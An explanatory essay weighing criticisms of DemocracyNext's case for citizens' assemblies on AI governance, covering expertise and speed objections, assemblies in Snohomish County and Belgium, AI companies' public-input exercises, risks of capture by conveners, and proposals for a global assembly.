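# Criticisms of DemocracyNext's citizens' assembly approach to AI governance, and its replies

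## What does DemocracyNext propose for AI, and what has it done?

A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, chosen by lottery, who learn about a public question, discuss it and make recommendations. DemocracyNext, an international non-profit institute, promotes these assemblies and tries to make them a permanent part of government. Claudia Chwalisz founded it in 2022 after four years leading work on citizen participation at the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. She and her colleagues want assemblies to help decide how societies develop, use and regulate artificial intelligence.

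### How an assembly works

An assembly starts with a convener, which is the government, company or other body that commissions it and will receive its recommendations. The convener usually sets the remit, meaning the question the members have to answer and any limits on the answer. In its *Frequently asked questions*, the AI & Democracy Foundation, an ally of DemocracyNext, gives whether to keep building nuclear power plants as an example of a narrow remit. The foundation says that a rule can also trigger an assembly at a fixed point in the policy process, or that civil society groups can choose the problem and call the assembly themselves.

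Organisers then choose members by lottery, which scholars call sortition. In principle, everyone in the population has a roughly equal chance of selection, but many people decline, so organisers usually draw again among those who accept, until the group resembles the population in age, sex, education and similar traits. Pay, childcare and help with elderly relatives allow more people to accept. Without that help, the group would tilt towards people with spare time and have a weaker claim to represent everyone else.

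Members next spend much of their time learning. They read briefing material, and hear from and question experts and groups with a stake in the outcome. The more intense processes can take over forty hours of each member's time. The learning leads into deliberation, in which members weigh evidence and reasons together before reaching a shared judgement. Trained facilitators keep the discussion structured and stop a few people from dominating it. Unlike a focus group, which collects people's existing opinions, an assembly is meant to show what they would conclude after studying the matter.

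The members finish by agreeing on recommendations, and DemocracyNext looks for agreement well beyond a bare majority. The convener then decides what to do with the recommendations, which are usually advisory. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, a manual for public bodies and campaigners, devotes one of its three parts to this stage; the other two cover designing the assembly and running the meetings. The guide cites a 2021 survey by the French university Sciences Po in which majorities of 55 to 71 per cent in France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom thought governments should have to carry out an assembly's recommendations. Some governments have gone part of the way by setting up permanent assemblies that have a basis in law and rotate their members.

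### The institute behind the proposal

Chwalisz was involved in several of those permanent bodies. At the OECD, from 2018 to 2022, she developed a set of standards and reports on deliberation that DemocracyNext's guide still follows. The institute, which she founded afterwards, describes itself as "not a practitioner organisation". It mostly advises cities, governments, cultural bodies and companies that want assemblies, publishes guidance, and trains local people to run the meetings. If a government called an assembly on AI with the institute's help, someone else would probably facilitate it.

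The institute's confidence comes from how widely the method has spread. The OECD had counted 733 processes up to October 2023, and *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) puts the worldwide total at more than 1,000. That total includes citizens' juries and related forums as well as assemblies in the narrow sense, and museums, universities, banks and pension funds convened some of them, as did governments. It therefore shows how widely organisations have tried the method, not how often states have referred hard decisions to it.

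### The case for assemblies on AI

DemocracyNext says on its AI governance page that most people accept that AI will change society a great deal, but disagree about which effects matter most, such as lost jobs, disinformation or threats to human survival. They also disagree about whether existing agencies, new national ones or an international body should regulate it. The institute argues that deciding whose values count is political work that must come before settling these other questions. It says this decision should not be left to company owners and their staff, experts or politicians alone.

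DemocracyNext argues for a lottery because AI affects everyone, not everyone can take part in every decision, and drawing lots lets people take turns. A reader could agree that choices about AI are political and still conclude that elected legislators should make them. The case for assemblies therefore also depends on the claim that elected institutions handle such questions badly, which DemocracyNext makes by describing ordinary politics as adversarial and zero-sum. The AI & Democracy Foundation adds that people chosen by lot, unlike elected politicians, have no donors to please, no re-election to worry about and no party base to perform for. The strength of the proposal depends more on this comparison with elected bodies than on anything specific to AI.

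The examples on the page come from other fields, including drug policy, biodiversity, urban planning, climate change and abortion. They are decent precedents for questions such as whether police should use face recognition, where a public body has the power to act and the dispute is largely about values, but weaker ones for decisions about today's most capable AI models, which a few companies build.

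Chwalisz developed the argument in late 2025, in an address to the Brussels conference of FARI, an institute for AI and the common good. She gave three reasons for treating the governance of AI as a democratic matter, which the institute summarised in DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*. The first was that technical systems raise questions of value. Engineering skill does not answer whether a school should install face recognition, whether police should use software to predict crime, or whether a computer should make decisions that shape a person's life, because these are questions about rights and justice. The second was speed. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, reached 100 million users in two months, and Chwalisz warned that if public debate arrives years after a technology does, norms will already have formed by default. The third was that knowledge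 is concentrated in a handful of private firms. When the companies that need oversight also employ most of the people able to carry it out, she argued, they end up writing the terms of their own regulation.

The point about values is the strongest of these reasons because it bears directly on who should decide. Speed is a reason to govern early, but it does not favour assemblies over a quick regulator, and supporters need to justify a method that takes weeks or months. The concentration of knowledge is a good reason not to leave decisions to the firms, but it also creates a difficulty for an assembly, because its members must learn about AI and many of the best-informed people work for those firms.

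The institute suggests on its AI governance page that deliberation may be a way to "slow things down just enough" for decisions to gain legitimacy and take safety into account, but Chwalisz said in Brussels that AI governance was not about slowing innovation down. Both can be true if deliberation slows only the decision to deploy a system in, say, a welfare office, while research continues elsewhere. For frontier AI, slowing decisions is harder to separate from slowing innovation, because a company that waits for an assembly before it trains or releases a model has slowed down.

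Chwalisz ended the address by arguing that experts can establish what is possible, but public deliberation should establish what is desirable. She was wary of the consultations that AI companies run for themselves and wanted to start with "AI localism", in which cities and regions govern AI, as a complement to international rules. Companies have trained their models on Wikipedia, public archives and government data that people had opened up for everyone's benefit, and some institutions have responded by closing their collections. Her last proposal, which had less to do with assemblies, was a data commons based on the work of the data-governance researcher Stefaan Verhulst. Communities would help oversee access, contributors would share in the benefits, and technical records would show where data came from.

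### What the institute has and has not done

DemocracyNext has argued for assemblies on AI more than it has worked on them. In May 2026 it still said on its AI governance page that it did not have "an active project on these questions", and invited possible partners to get in touch. The text may be some years old, since it relies on an OECD count from November 2021. But DemocracyNext ended its account of the Brussels address similarly, by expressing interest in the subject and asking for partners and support.

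DemocracyNext's latest proposal, in a newsletter of 2 October 2026, is bolder. It called on the European Union to create a European citizens' assembly as a fourth branch of government and to support new democratic institutions by "legally enforcing the Global Citizens' Assembly on AI". Legal force would take such an assembly well beyond the advisory role that most have had. The proposal is a demand on the EU rather than a project of DemocracyNext's own. In the same month, the institute's homepage listed its practical work under cities and regions, culture, the economy and the "more-than-human" world, and placed technology and AI under research. Critics can therefore examine the proposal, but DemocracyNext has apparently not run an assembly on AI that they could assess.

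Most of the institute's recent work with AI concerns something else: the use of AI inside assemblies on any subject. A city might call an assembly on housing and use software to transcribe the discussions, translate them or summarise long briefing papers. That may make the assembly cheaper or easier to join, but it gives residents no say over AI. In a 2025 paper Sammy McKinney, the institute's fellow for AI and deliberation, and Chwalisz described five ways in which deliberation could grow, and looked at where AI might help with each:

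- more participants in a process
- higher levels of government
- a larger number of processes
- deeper impact
- better deliberation

In their 2026 paper, Chwalisz and colleagues discuss the risk that such tools could weaken the civic abilities assemblies are supposed to build.

Using AI tools in assemblies is a separate subject from giving residents a say over AI companies, though the two are easy to confuse because the same people work on both and use "AI" in the titles of both kinds of work. An objection to chatbots that write consensus statements doesn't settle whether residents should have a say over the companies that build chatbots. Nor is a successful trial of translation software much evidence that they should.

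### Allies

The AI & Democracy Foundation is DemocracyNext's closest organisational ally. The two organisations convene the Deliberation & Technology Network (DelibTech Network), which Chwalisz and McKinney help to lead. Unlike DemocracyNext, the foundation concentrates on AI governance. It has supported Meta and OpenAI in pilot projects, and according to its *Frequently asked questions*, it hopes AI companies will eventually commit irrevocably to requiring democratic participation in certain high-stakes decisions. Like DemocracyNext, it leaves others to run most processes.

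Audrey Tang is a member of DemocracyNext's International Advisory Council. Tang was Taiwan's first digital minister and, according to DemocracyNext's *Audrey Tang*, helped develop vTaiwan, an online platform for public participation in policy.

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and one of the best-known academic defenders of citizens' assemblies, has a looser connection to DemocracyNext. Her author profile at The Conversation, an outlet for academic writers, lists her as an adviser to the institute, but DemocracyNext's *Our Team* page did not list her among its council members in May 2026. She also advised OpenAI in 2023 on a programme that paid ten teams to prototype ways of gathering public input. Her arguments are best read as those of an independent theorist rather than as DemocracyNext's own.

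That caution matters because the most ambitious plans for assemblies on AI have come from Landemore and Tang. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, which they wrote with Andrew Sorota in 2023, made an early public case for such assemblies. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, from August 2026, laid out a plan in three tiers. AI companies would first use their chatbots to consult people around the world, which could yield a draft statement of principles within months. People would then test and correct the draft in online discussions with AI facilitators. Local and national assemblies would follow, leading to a global assembly that could ratify or replace the earlier text. She chose this order because she feared there might be no time to begin with the assemblies. The plan combines the two subjects by using AI to deliberate about AI.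 It would also need help from AI companies, whose consultations Chwalisz distrusts.

A month later, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) compared the race between AI developers to a stag hunt, a situation from game theory in which hunters can bring down a stag only if all of them hold their positions, while any one of them can leave to catch a hare. They all prefer the stag, but a hunter who expects the others to leave will go after the hare. On this view, companies and governments would each gain from a shared slowdown but keep racing because they do not trust their rivals to join. Trust would require outside checks on what the companies are doing and a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators brought in by the companies cannot be that witness for a rival government, so Landemore and Tang look to a global citizens' assembly independent of both companies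 and states. The comparison holds only if all the racers prefer a joint slowdown to winning, because reassurance would not stop one that would rather win.

A separate campaign, Citizens' Track on AI, also wants global citizen deliberation, along with community assemblies, to have a place in international AI governance. The group Connected by Data acts as its interim secretariat.

Critics have rarely singled out DemocracyNext. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics*, for instance, objects to the attention that researchers give to sortition and deliberation, and names Landemore as a leading proponent. Most objections have been to assemblies in general or to any kind of public input on AI. Critics say that randomly chosen people lack the expertise, that assemblies work too slowly and cannot reach a global industry, that their conveners can steer them,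 and that governments and companies often ignore the results. Some democratic theorists and AI safety researchers also argue that a small group drawn by lot is the wrong kind of body for the job.

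## Can randomly chosen people judge AI well enough and fast enough?

Members of a citizens' assembly typically get about forty hours to learn a subject and agree on what to do about it, which looks too short for many questions about AI. Full-time researchers disagree about whether a new model could help someone carry out a serious attack, or whether it will behave in use as it did in testing. A member who hears two of them contradict each other cannot repeat their experiments, and may end up trusting the more confident speaker. Even a fair and sensible group will probably misjudge what to do about a system if it badly misjudges how dangerous the system is. For the same reason, few people would hand vaccine policy to a group that had spent a few months reading about vaccines. Critics make this objection to assemblies and public input in general, not to DemocracyNext in particular.

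### Facts for experts, values for everyone

Supporters usually reply that experts should say what is likely to happen, while residents should say which outcomes they want and how much risk they would accept. Chwalisz argued this in Brussels. The AI & Democracy Foundation, an ally, argues similarly in *AI is a complex, technical policy area. Shouldn't experts make the decisions?* (2026) that assemblies' remits should keep to normative or political questions as far as possible. It admits that nobody can completely separate these from technical questions, since technical choices in large AI systems also affect who gains and who loses. It adds that randomly selected groups have made good decisions even in highly technical fields, citing processes run by Sciencewise, a publicly funded UK body.

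The division works well enough for questions such as whether police should scan faces at a football match. Engineers can measure how often the software gets a face wrong, and members who know the figure can decide whether the gain is worth the errors. It works less well when the risk itself is in dispute. In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations, citing a leap in its hacking ability. The organisations were to use the model to secure their software. In June *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but found it unclear how much better the model was in practice at finding them.

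Suppose an assembly had been asked to decide whether Anthropic could release that model to everyone. Its members could have said how much harm they would tolerate in return for better-defended software. But to decide, they would also have needed to know how much harm to expect, and the evidence on that was mixed. They would have had to choose which experts to believe, which is a judgement of fact, however carefully the remit was worded.

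The assembly's members would still have had part of the decision to make. When the evidence is mixed, either the company has to show that a model is safe enough or the regulator has to show that it is too dangerous, and technical skill does not settle which of them should. An assembly could also have answered with a rule, such as requiring a company to restrict a model whenever independent testers cannot rule out a given level of harm. The members would then make the value judgments and leave the factual ones to the testers. This division therefore suits rules made in advance much better than verdicts on single models.

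In its answers to common questions, DemocracyNext goes further and says that diverse groups are more likely to reach better decisions than homogeneous ones, including groups of experts, because they bring more perspectives and new ideas. It mentions hundreds of past assemblies as support, along with research suggesting that groups reason better about complex matters if their members first spend time getting to know one another. Neither compares residents with specialists on the same technical question. A panel of engineers, nurses, lawyers and security researchers would also be diverse, so the claim supports choosing such a panel as much as it supports a lottery.

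Diversity helps only if members each know something useful and can recognise a better answer when they hear one. A social worker may well know things about emergency calls that a software engineer doesn't, but it is harder to see what she would add to an estimate of a model's hacking ability. In their 2026 paper, Chwalisz and colleagues note that some advocates stress the idea that diverse, informed groups can reason better than narrow expert panels, but they base their own case on what the members learn.

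### Assemblies that have dealt with AI

In May and June 2026, Snohomish County, in Washington State, held what the organisers believe was the first assembly on AI in the United States. Local reporters had found from public records that city staff in the area were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails, write speeches and draft policy. Two county councillors, Nate Nehring and Jared Mead, then sponsored a resolution in support of an assembly on whether and how the county government should use AI. Civic Genius, a non-profit, ran the meetings over three weekends.

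Accounts differ on how many people took part. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* reports that 40 residents started work on the first weekend, and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, an announcement of an online event about the assembly, also gives 40. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), the fullest account, gives 29. The lower number is probably right for the final vote, because KNKX reports one result as 79 per cent, which matches 23 votes out of 29 but no possible split of 40 votes. If eleven people dropped out, the assembly lost more than a quarter of its members, which weakens its claim to resemble the county.

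Members heard from law and IT professors, leaders of AI companies and a former prime minister of Norway. They also reviewed a list of AI tools that the county already used, including licence-plate cameras and a program that helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers. No county employee spoke to them. The county executive kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence, though Nehring had recommended sending people from the IT department, and several members wondered why they could not question the people they were writing policy for. One group proposed that the county stop using any system with an error rate above 15 per cent, and others wanted a limit closer to 5 per cent. How many errors to tolerate is a question of values, but the answer should also depend on how often staff make the same mistakes without the software, and county staff were the obvious people to ask about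 that.

Each proposal needed 80 per cent support, and 35 of more than 50 passed. The members recommended that:

- humans should always make the final decision
- staff should disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails
- the county should tell people whenever they are dealing with an AI system
- residents should have legal recourse if their data leaks
- a "human oversight board" of independent technical experts, residents and county employees should watch over the county's systems

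One member said the board should classify each system by risk and work out how to audit it. In effect, the members came up with their own way to separate values from facts, setting the principles themselves and leaving the technical checking to a body that included experts. The proposal that got 79 per cent, one vote short of passing with 29 people voting, was that the county should use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace whole departments.

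Some members also changed their minds. A software engineer who had come to promote efficiency said he now gave more weight to social effects, and a self-described Luddite who had hoped to stop everything came to see that AI could be useful for translation. These are a few people's own accounts, and nobody has published a test of what the whole group learned. Other members found the remit too narrow. Facilitators kept steering discussion back to matters the county controls, so a few members wrote their own proposals on the environment, which the organisers agreed to append to the report.

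The county's response has been friendly but so far inconclusive. Before the meetings, HeraldNet's editorial *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* reported that the council was expected to say which proposals it would and would not carry out, and why. In *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* (Sanford, 2026), Mead said that the council probably could not adopt all of them but that he would be disappointed if it filed them away. *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reported that the council recognised the assembly's work in July. There is no public sign that it had adopted any of the 35 proposals by early December.

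Belgium had tried something broader two years earlier, while it held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU. *How Belgium is Giving Citizens a Say on AI* (Wetherall-Grujić, 2024) describes a panel of 60 residents aged 16 and over, a third of them under 25, who met for three weekends between February and April 2024. The organisers invited 16,200 people, of whom just over 1,000 were interested. Members chose their own themes, from health and education to defence and the EU's place in the world. Jonathan Moskovic, a member of the panel's oversight committee, said that nothing should be "too complex for citizens to have a say on". That is a modest standard, which the panel tested only to a limited extent. The organisers wanted to inform the EU's later plans for AI, and said they would count the panel a success if policymakers took its findings into account or a later presidency held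 its own assembly.

The Snohomish assembly is better evidence because its members had to agree on specific rules. But a county's own use of AI is a much easier subject than the risks of frontier models. The county chooses what it buys, can usually cancel a contract that goes wrong, and serves residents who have phoned public offices themselves. An assembly on frontier risk would judge systems that a few companies control, harms that may not have happened yet, and mistakes that might be impossible to undo.

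### Can an assembly keep up?

DemocracyNext's assembly guide allows at least two months to secure a commitment from the authorities and design the process, and up to two more for the lottery. The members then need at least four full days together, often spread over several months. Suppose a government had decided on 1 April 2026 to call an assembly on whether companies should release models with the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview. It would have finished the design at the start of June and barely posted the invitations by 9 June. That day, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Members could have met in August and reported by the end of the month at the earliest, nearly three months after the launch. At a more usual pace, they would have reported in the autumn.

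That timetable is realistic. In Snohomish, about ten months passed between the news reports and the date set for presenting the recommendations to the council. The Belgian panel was only a few weeks into its work when the European Parliament held its final debate on the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Chwalisz and colleagues themselves call such processes slow and resource-intensive.

DemocracyNext replies that slowing things down a little is part of the purpose. In the example, Anthropic would have had to hold back Claude Fable 5 for about twelve weeks, a delay that a cautious regulator might accept. But the reply only works if someone can make the company wait. An advisory assembly can't, so without a law requiring the wait, its judgment would come too late.

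A standing assembly would save much of the preparation. DemocracyNext argues that permanent bodies make each round of deliberation easier and cheaper to organise, and cites the one in Ostbelgien, the German-speaking region of Belgium. With a budget, a secretariat and members already in place, a panel might meet within weeks. It would still need time to learn, and because its members rotate, new ones would have to learn from the beginning about a subject that had since changed.

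Setting limits in advance is more promising. A scheme that has circulated in online discussion of AI governance shows how this might work by separating four tasks. If a model begins to behave dangerously after its release, specialists have to diagnose the fault, perhaps within hours. An assembly is badly suited to this task, which is urgent and may involve details that would help someone cause harm if they spread. Officials then have to choose an emergency response, which also cannot wait, but an assembly could decide beforehand what they may do, such as whether they can shut down a service that hospitals rely on. An assembly is well suited to the other two tasks, which are saying in calmer times what society values and how much risk it will bear, and reviewing afterwards whether the institutions acted legitimately.

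This arrangement answers most of the objection about speed and some of the objection about expertise, but it depends on foresight. A limit on hacking ability has to specify a test and a score, and the people who write it may not anticipate what form the next danger will take. An assembly would have to revisit its limits regularly, which is another argument for a standing assembly.

Of the allies, Landemore concedes the most, because her three-tier plan puts the assemblies last in case there is no time for them. If time did run out, the first tier, a worldwide chatbot consultation, would at least have produced a draft.

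The first tier could be quick. Landemore notes that in 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries in a single week. But people who answer a chatbot's questions have not heard from experts or argued with anyone who disagrees, so the plan gains speed by giving up the part of an assembly that was supposed to make its members competent. She accepts that a draft produced this way would have limited legitimacy. She also cites a comparison by *The Economist* of 25 leading models with surveys of people in 88 countries, in which some models' answers were more secular or more individualist than those of any country surveyed, so the software that summarises people's answers might bias the summary. Her remedy is to let people correct the draft in the later tiers, but those tiers may come too late.

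### Doubts among people who work on AI risk

AI safety researchers appear to have published very little under their own names against citizens' assemblies. People raise these doubts mainly in online forums about catastrophic risks from AI, and forum posts are a poor guide to how common the view is in the field.

One prediction is that a group chosen by lot would defer to prevailing expert opinion. If asked how much risk to accept in return for faster progress, it would hear from experts for some months and then recommend that AI development continue at roughly its present pace, perhaps a little slower, with more regulation of familiar problems such as job losses and harm to children. To anyone who thinks the prevailing opinion is dangerously complacent, the assembly would be adding public consent to a mistake. The Snohomish result loosely fits the prediction, since members who wanted no AI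 and members who wanted a great deal of it settled on regulated use. But that was one assembly on an easier subject. Where experts are openly split, an assembly has no single opinion to defer to, and much would depend on who chose the witnesses.

A more radical doubt is that no voting procedure could help people control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. On this view, the voters would be like chimpanzees planning how to manage humanity for the benefit of chimpanzees, because they would not understand most of what was going on. If that is right, it counts equally against parliaments, expert agencies and the companies themselves. It is also a reason to decide whether to build such a system while people still can. An assembly could take up that question, as Landemore and Tang propose with their global assembly on the pace of AI.

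### Could language models deliberate in people's place?

Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, was friendlier to mini-publics and looked for a way around their cost and slowness. *A proposal for importing society's values* (Leike, 2023) begins with the many small value judgements a chatbot has to make, such as whether to refuse a request for a racist joke or what to say about abortion. Company staff write most of the policies for these cases. A reasonably representative mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so nobody could convene one for each of millions of such questions.

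Leike proposed simulating mini-publics. A developer would first collect difficult questions of value, then pay people from varied backgrounds to deliberate on them with the help of an AI assistant, and record what they said. Each participant would also write a page or two about the experiences and convictions behind their views. The developer would train a language model on these records to imitate each person, given that person's background. Copies of the model, each given a different background, would then debate new questions, and the system would combine their conclusions through a compromise or a vote. The process might take minutes. Leike imagined a button beside each ChatGPT answer that users could press to object, starting a simulated mini-public on whether the answer was appropriate.

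Leike wrote that people should always take part in important decisions, through real mini-publics or other democratic institutions, and he saw simulated mini-publics as a cheap approximation for the rest. The measure he cared about most was whether a simulated group would reach the same decision as a real one, which developers can check only by convening real groups. He also listed drawbacks: the model may reproduce stereotypes, it is hard to simulate a person changing their mind, and no one can be held responsible when a decision turns out badly.

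Chwalisz and colleagues argue against this kind of substitution, though they mainly criticise newer tools that build a synthetic population from behavioural data and use it to predict what the public would think. They compare the skills of deliberation to muscles, which weaken without use, and name seven: self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability, collaboration, imagination and facilitation. They judge a tool by whether people keep the skill once the tool is gone, as people who train on an abacus can still do arithmetic without one. By that standard, transcription and translation tools do almost no harm. A synthetic population fails completely, because it "learns nothing, listens to no one" and makes no citizen more capable. They add that its output is largely an average of the views people already hold, whereas members of a real assembly improve on those views by working through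 each other's objections.

The point about averages has less force against Leike, whose simulated participants would argue with one another and whose model would learn from recorded deliberations. But Leike admits that changes of mind are hard to simulate, which supports the point. The argument about muscles applies to any simulation that replaces deliberation people would otherwise have done. Nobody would have called an assembly about a single chatbot answer, so automating that judgement deprives no one of practice. Chwalisz and colleagues also say they have had to reason about these tools' likely effects on people's abilities, because many of the tools have not yet been tested for such effects.

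The conflict is sharpest over medium-sized decisions. A county that considers twenty AI tools a year cannot hold an assembly on each, and if a simulation gives a plausible answer for a few dollars, officials may see little reason to keep paying for real assemblies.

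## Who would convene an assembly on AI, and would anyone act on it?

Someone has to call an assembly, pay for it and choose its question. For AI, the most likely conveners are governments that want the technology and companies that sell it. Critics of assemblies in general worry about capture, in which a convener steers the result without pressuring any member. An AI company could ask how its chatbot should talk about religion but not whether it should train the next model. It could invite witnesses who share its view of the risks. If the members still reached a conclusion the company disliked, it could ignore them.

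*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an advocate's essay on sortition and AI, replies that random selection "shields against capture". A lottery does protect the membership, because nobody can pack a group chosen by lot or lobby its members before the draw. But it doesn't affect the remit, the witnesses or the response, which give a convener most of its influence.

### Exercises run by AI companies

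Meta has involved the most people. In 2022 it held a Community Forum on bullying in virtual reality with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, where nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries met in small online groups. Two more forums, in 2023 and 2024, each had more than 1,000 participants and covered generative AI, including how open chatbots should be with users and how companies should keep people's data. Alice Siu of the Stanford lab, which built the online platform, reports in Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues' *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* that participants changed their opinions and came to trust democratic processes more. It is harder to establish what Meta itself changed.

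OpenAI chose the ten teams for its 2023 programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, from nearly 1,000 applicants. Landemore, its former adviser, wrote in 2026 that the programme never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support. OpenAI also worked in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, on a ranked list of the AI risks that most worried the US public. The non-profit said in *Alignment Assemblies* that the list would inform the tests models have to pass before release.

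The clearest result came from Anthropic, which worked with the same non-profit in 2023. About 1,000 Americans contributed principles for a chatbot's behaviour, and Anthropic trained a model on them. In some areas the model gave less biased answers than one trained on staff-written principles. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the "constitution" that sets out how its Claude 3 models should behave. But a small internal team wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026. As Landemore points out, the team consulted the model itself and some outside experts, but not the public.

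Chwalisz said in Brussels that such exercises set useful precedents, but she also made three criticisms of them. According to DemocracyNext's summary, the first was that the companies set the agenda and often keep the key questions off it. The second was that the public's input is only advisory. The third was that the methods fall short of democratic standards: meetings are online only, samples are narrow, effects are unclear, and people who know little about AI are excluded. She asked whether a process commissioned by the organisation it is supposed to govern can ever be genuine oversight, or whether it is a sophisticated way of seeking legitimacy.

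Poor methods are the easiest of these faults to fix, since any of the companies could afford a proper assembly. But a better assembly with the same limits on its power might do more harm, because it would lend more authority to whatever the company did next. A company's motives are a poor test, since it can be sincere and also want legitimacy. A more useful test is whether public input has ever stopped a company from doing something profitable that it wanted to do, and none of these exercises is known to have done so.

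The AI & Democracy Foundation starts from a similar worry but works with the companies. Its *Frequently asked questions* says that deliberation is especially valuable where politicians or chief executives have dangerous conflicts of interest. The foundation therefore hopes to get irrevocable commitments from AI companies. A company might, for example, write into its charter that any model scoring above a given level on a hacking test must go before an assembly. Managers could then no longer choose whether or when to consult the public. That would answer much of Chwalisz's complaint about the agenda, though the assembly would also need power over the decision. No leading AI company appears to have made such a commitment.

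Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas have proposed replacing or supplementing OpenAI's appointed board members with an assembly drawn from all over the world. Landemore repeats the proposal in an article for Democracy Without Borders, a group that campaigns for global democracy. A board has more power than an adviser, but OpenAI's history suggests that this power can be fragile. Its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days, after staff and investors revolted.

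### DemocracyNext's safeguards

DemocracyNext's assembly guide contains its fullest answer to capture. DemocracyNext recommends that a convener should:

- commit in public to responding to the recommendations or acting on them, and report regularly on those it accepts
- leave the running of the assembly to a separate organisation, which has the final say on the process
- accept an oversight group, such as a university, that can settle disputes
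- disclose who is paying, and publish the briefing papers and evidence
- let members choose some of the speakers and have the last word on how their recommendations are phrased
- pay for an independent evaluation if the assembly lasts a significant time

These rules would have improved all the company exercises, but they do less to improve the remit. DemocracyNext wants a neutral question in plain language, but "How should the police use face recognition?" sounds neutral and still assumes that they should use it. The experts who assemble the briefing material answer to nobody in particular, but the project team that appoints them includes the convener's own representatives. An AI company could therefore follow the guide closely and still help to choose who briefs the members. Much of the evidence about an unreleased model would also exist only inside the company, and a rule about publishing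 evidence would not cover anything the company withheld.

DemocracyNext admits in *Where can I learn more about Citizens’ Assemblies?* that nobody can always hold the convener to account. It relies instead on the recommendations being good and well publicized, which makes them awkward to ignore. That may work on a mayor who faces an election, but it may work less well on a company's managers, who answer to owners and customers.

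Advocates of assemblies have funders too. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute notes that AI companies fund some of the democracy research that draws on sortition and deliberation. DemocracyNext asks for donations on its homepage, but that doesn't show how much of its income comes from foundations, clients or companies. By the standard in its own guide, DemocracyNext should disclose this before it helps with an assembly on AI.

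### A global assembly without a global government

Even an assembly that nobody had captured would have trouble getting AI companies to act on its decisions. A Belgian panel cannot bind a developer in California or Hangzhou, and no world authority could convene a global assembly and enforce its decisions. Landemore suggests that the UN convene a final global assembly, partly so that technology companies don't end up owning a process they began. She compares the outcome to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce, though governments that ignore it suffer some damage to their reputations. Countries that refused to take part might also lose access to joint safety research or favourable supplies of chips. That threat matters most for the United States but is weakest there, because American companies design most of the advanced chips.

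Landemore and Tang's case in their September 2026 essay is stronger because it doesn't depend on enforcement. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI models to improve more slowly and promised outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Altman made the same promise within hours. Landemore and Tang argue that the companies still could not slow down by agreement, because American companies compete with each other while the United States competes with China. The fear of losing to China is the main American argument against binding domestic rules.

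Their stag hunt makes this a problem of trust, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a joint slowdown is worth 4 to each government, racing is worth 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. A government that thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p* expects 4*p* from slowing down and 3 from racing, so it should slow down only if *p* is above three-quarters. A trusted witness could raise its confidence past that point without any power to punish. But if racing ahead of a rival that had slowed down were worth 5, racing would be the better choice at every value of *p*, so a witness would not change the decision.

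It is less clear why the witness should be a citizens' assembly. Its members could not search a data centre for a secret training run. Inspectors would have to, and an inspectorate that both governments trusted might provide enough confidence by itself. An assembly could add a judgement about what pace is safe enough, which is partly a question of values that neither government would want the other to answer alone. Each government might still doubt members who lived under the other, especially if those members could not safely criticise their own government. The proposal depends on whether Washington or Beijing would believe such a body, and nobody has tested that.

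The attempts under way are more modest. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United Nations (2026) described it as a place to discuss cooperation and share good practice. In a white paper published to coincide with the opening, Citizens' Track on AI asks the leaders of such forums to create "docking points", where they would hear and consider the results of public deliberations from around the world. Drawing on experience from climate negotiations, the campaign says that participation can break deadlocks between states and companies and make governance harder to capture.

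Officials would have plenty of public input to consider, but no one is obliged to respond to it. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN this week* (2026) reports that a case book launched alongside the white paper covers more than 80 public exercises on AI in five years, with over 200,000 participants from more than 95 countries. The recurring themes CADE identifies in the co-chairs' summary include gaps between rich and poor countries, human rights and the involvement of organised groups, but not citizens' assemblies. In September, the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) found that governments and companies still had no consensus on the risks, the safeguards or who should set them. The campaign's next opportunities are a second dialogue in New York in May 2027 and an AI summit in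 Geneva the same year.

Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) lists five options for global deliberation, including an expert body with money to commission work from existing assemblies. This option would avoid the need for a world convener. The body might, for example, pay a standing assembly on climate to consider the environmental effects of AI. This could start soon and at little cost, but whoever held the money would choose the questions.

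DemocracyNext addresses its demand for a legally enforced global assembly to the EU, which has power over foreign companies because it can set conditions for selling in Europe. European law could give an assembly's decisions some force well beyond Europe. But EU institutions would first have to agree to be bound by a body they did not control, and they have shown no sign of wanting that.

### How far can local rules reach?

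Chwalisz is more hopeful about AI localism. She and Verhulst argue that cities and regions often succeed where global efforts stall, because they know local conditions, residents trust them more and they can test a rule and change it quickly. In her Brussels address, she said researchers had documented more than 150 examples, including cities assessing an algorithm's likely effects before using it and residents helping to decide how local services use AI. The total is evidence that local governments are active, but it doesn't measure how many of the rules worked or how many came from assemblies.

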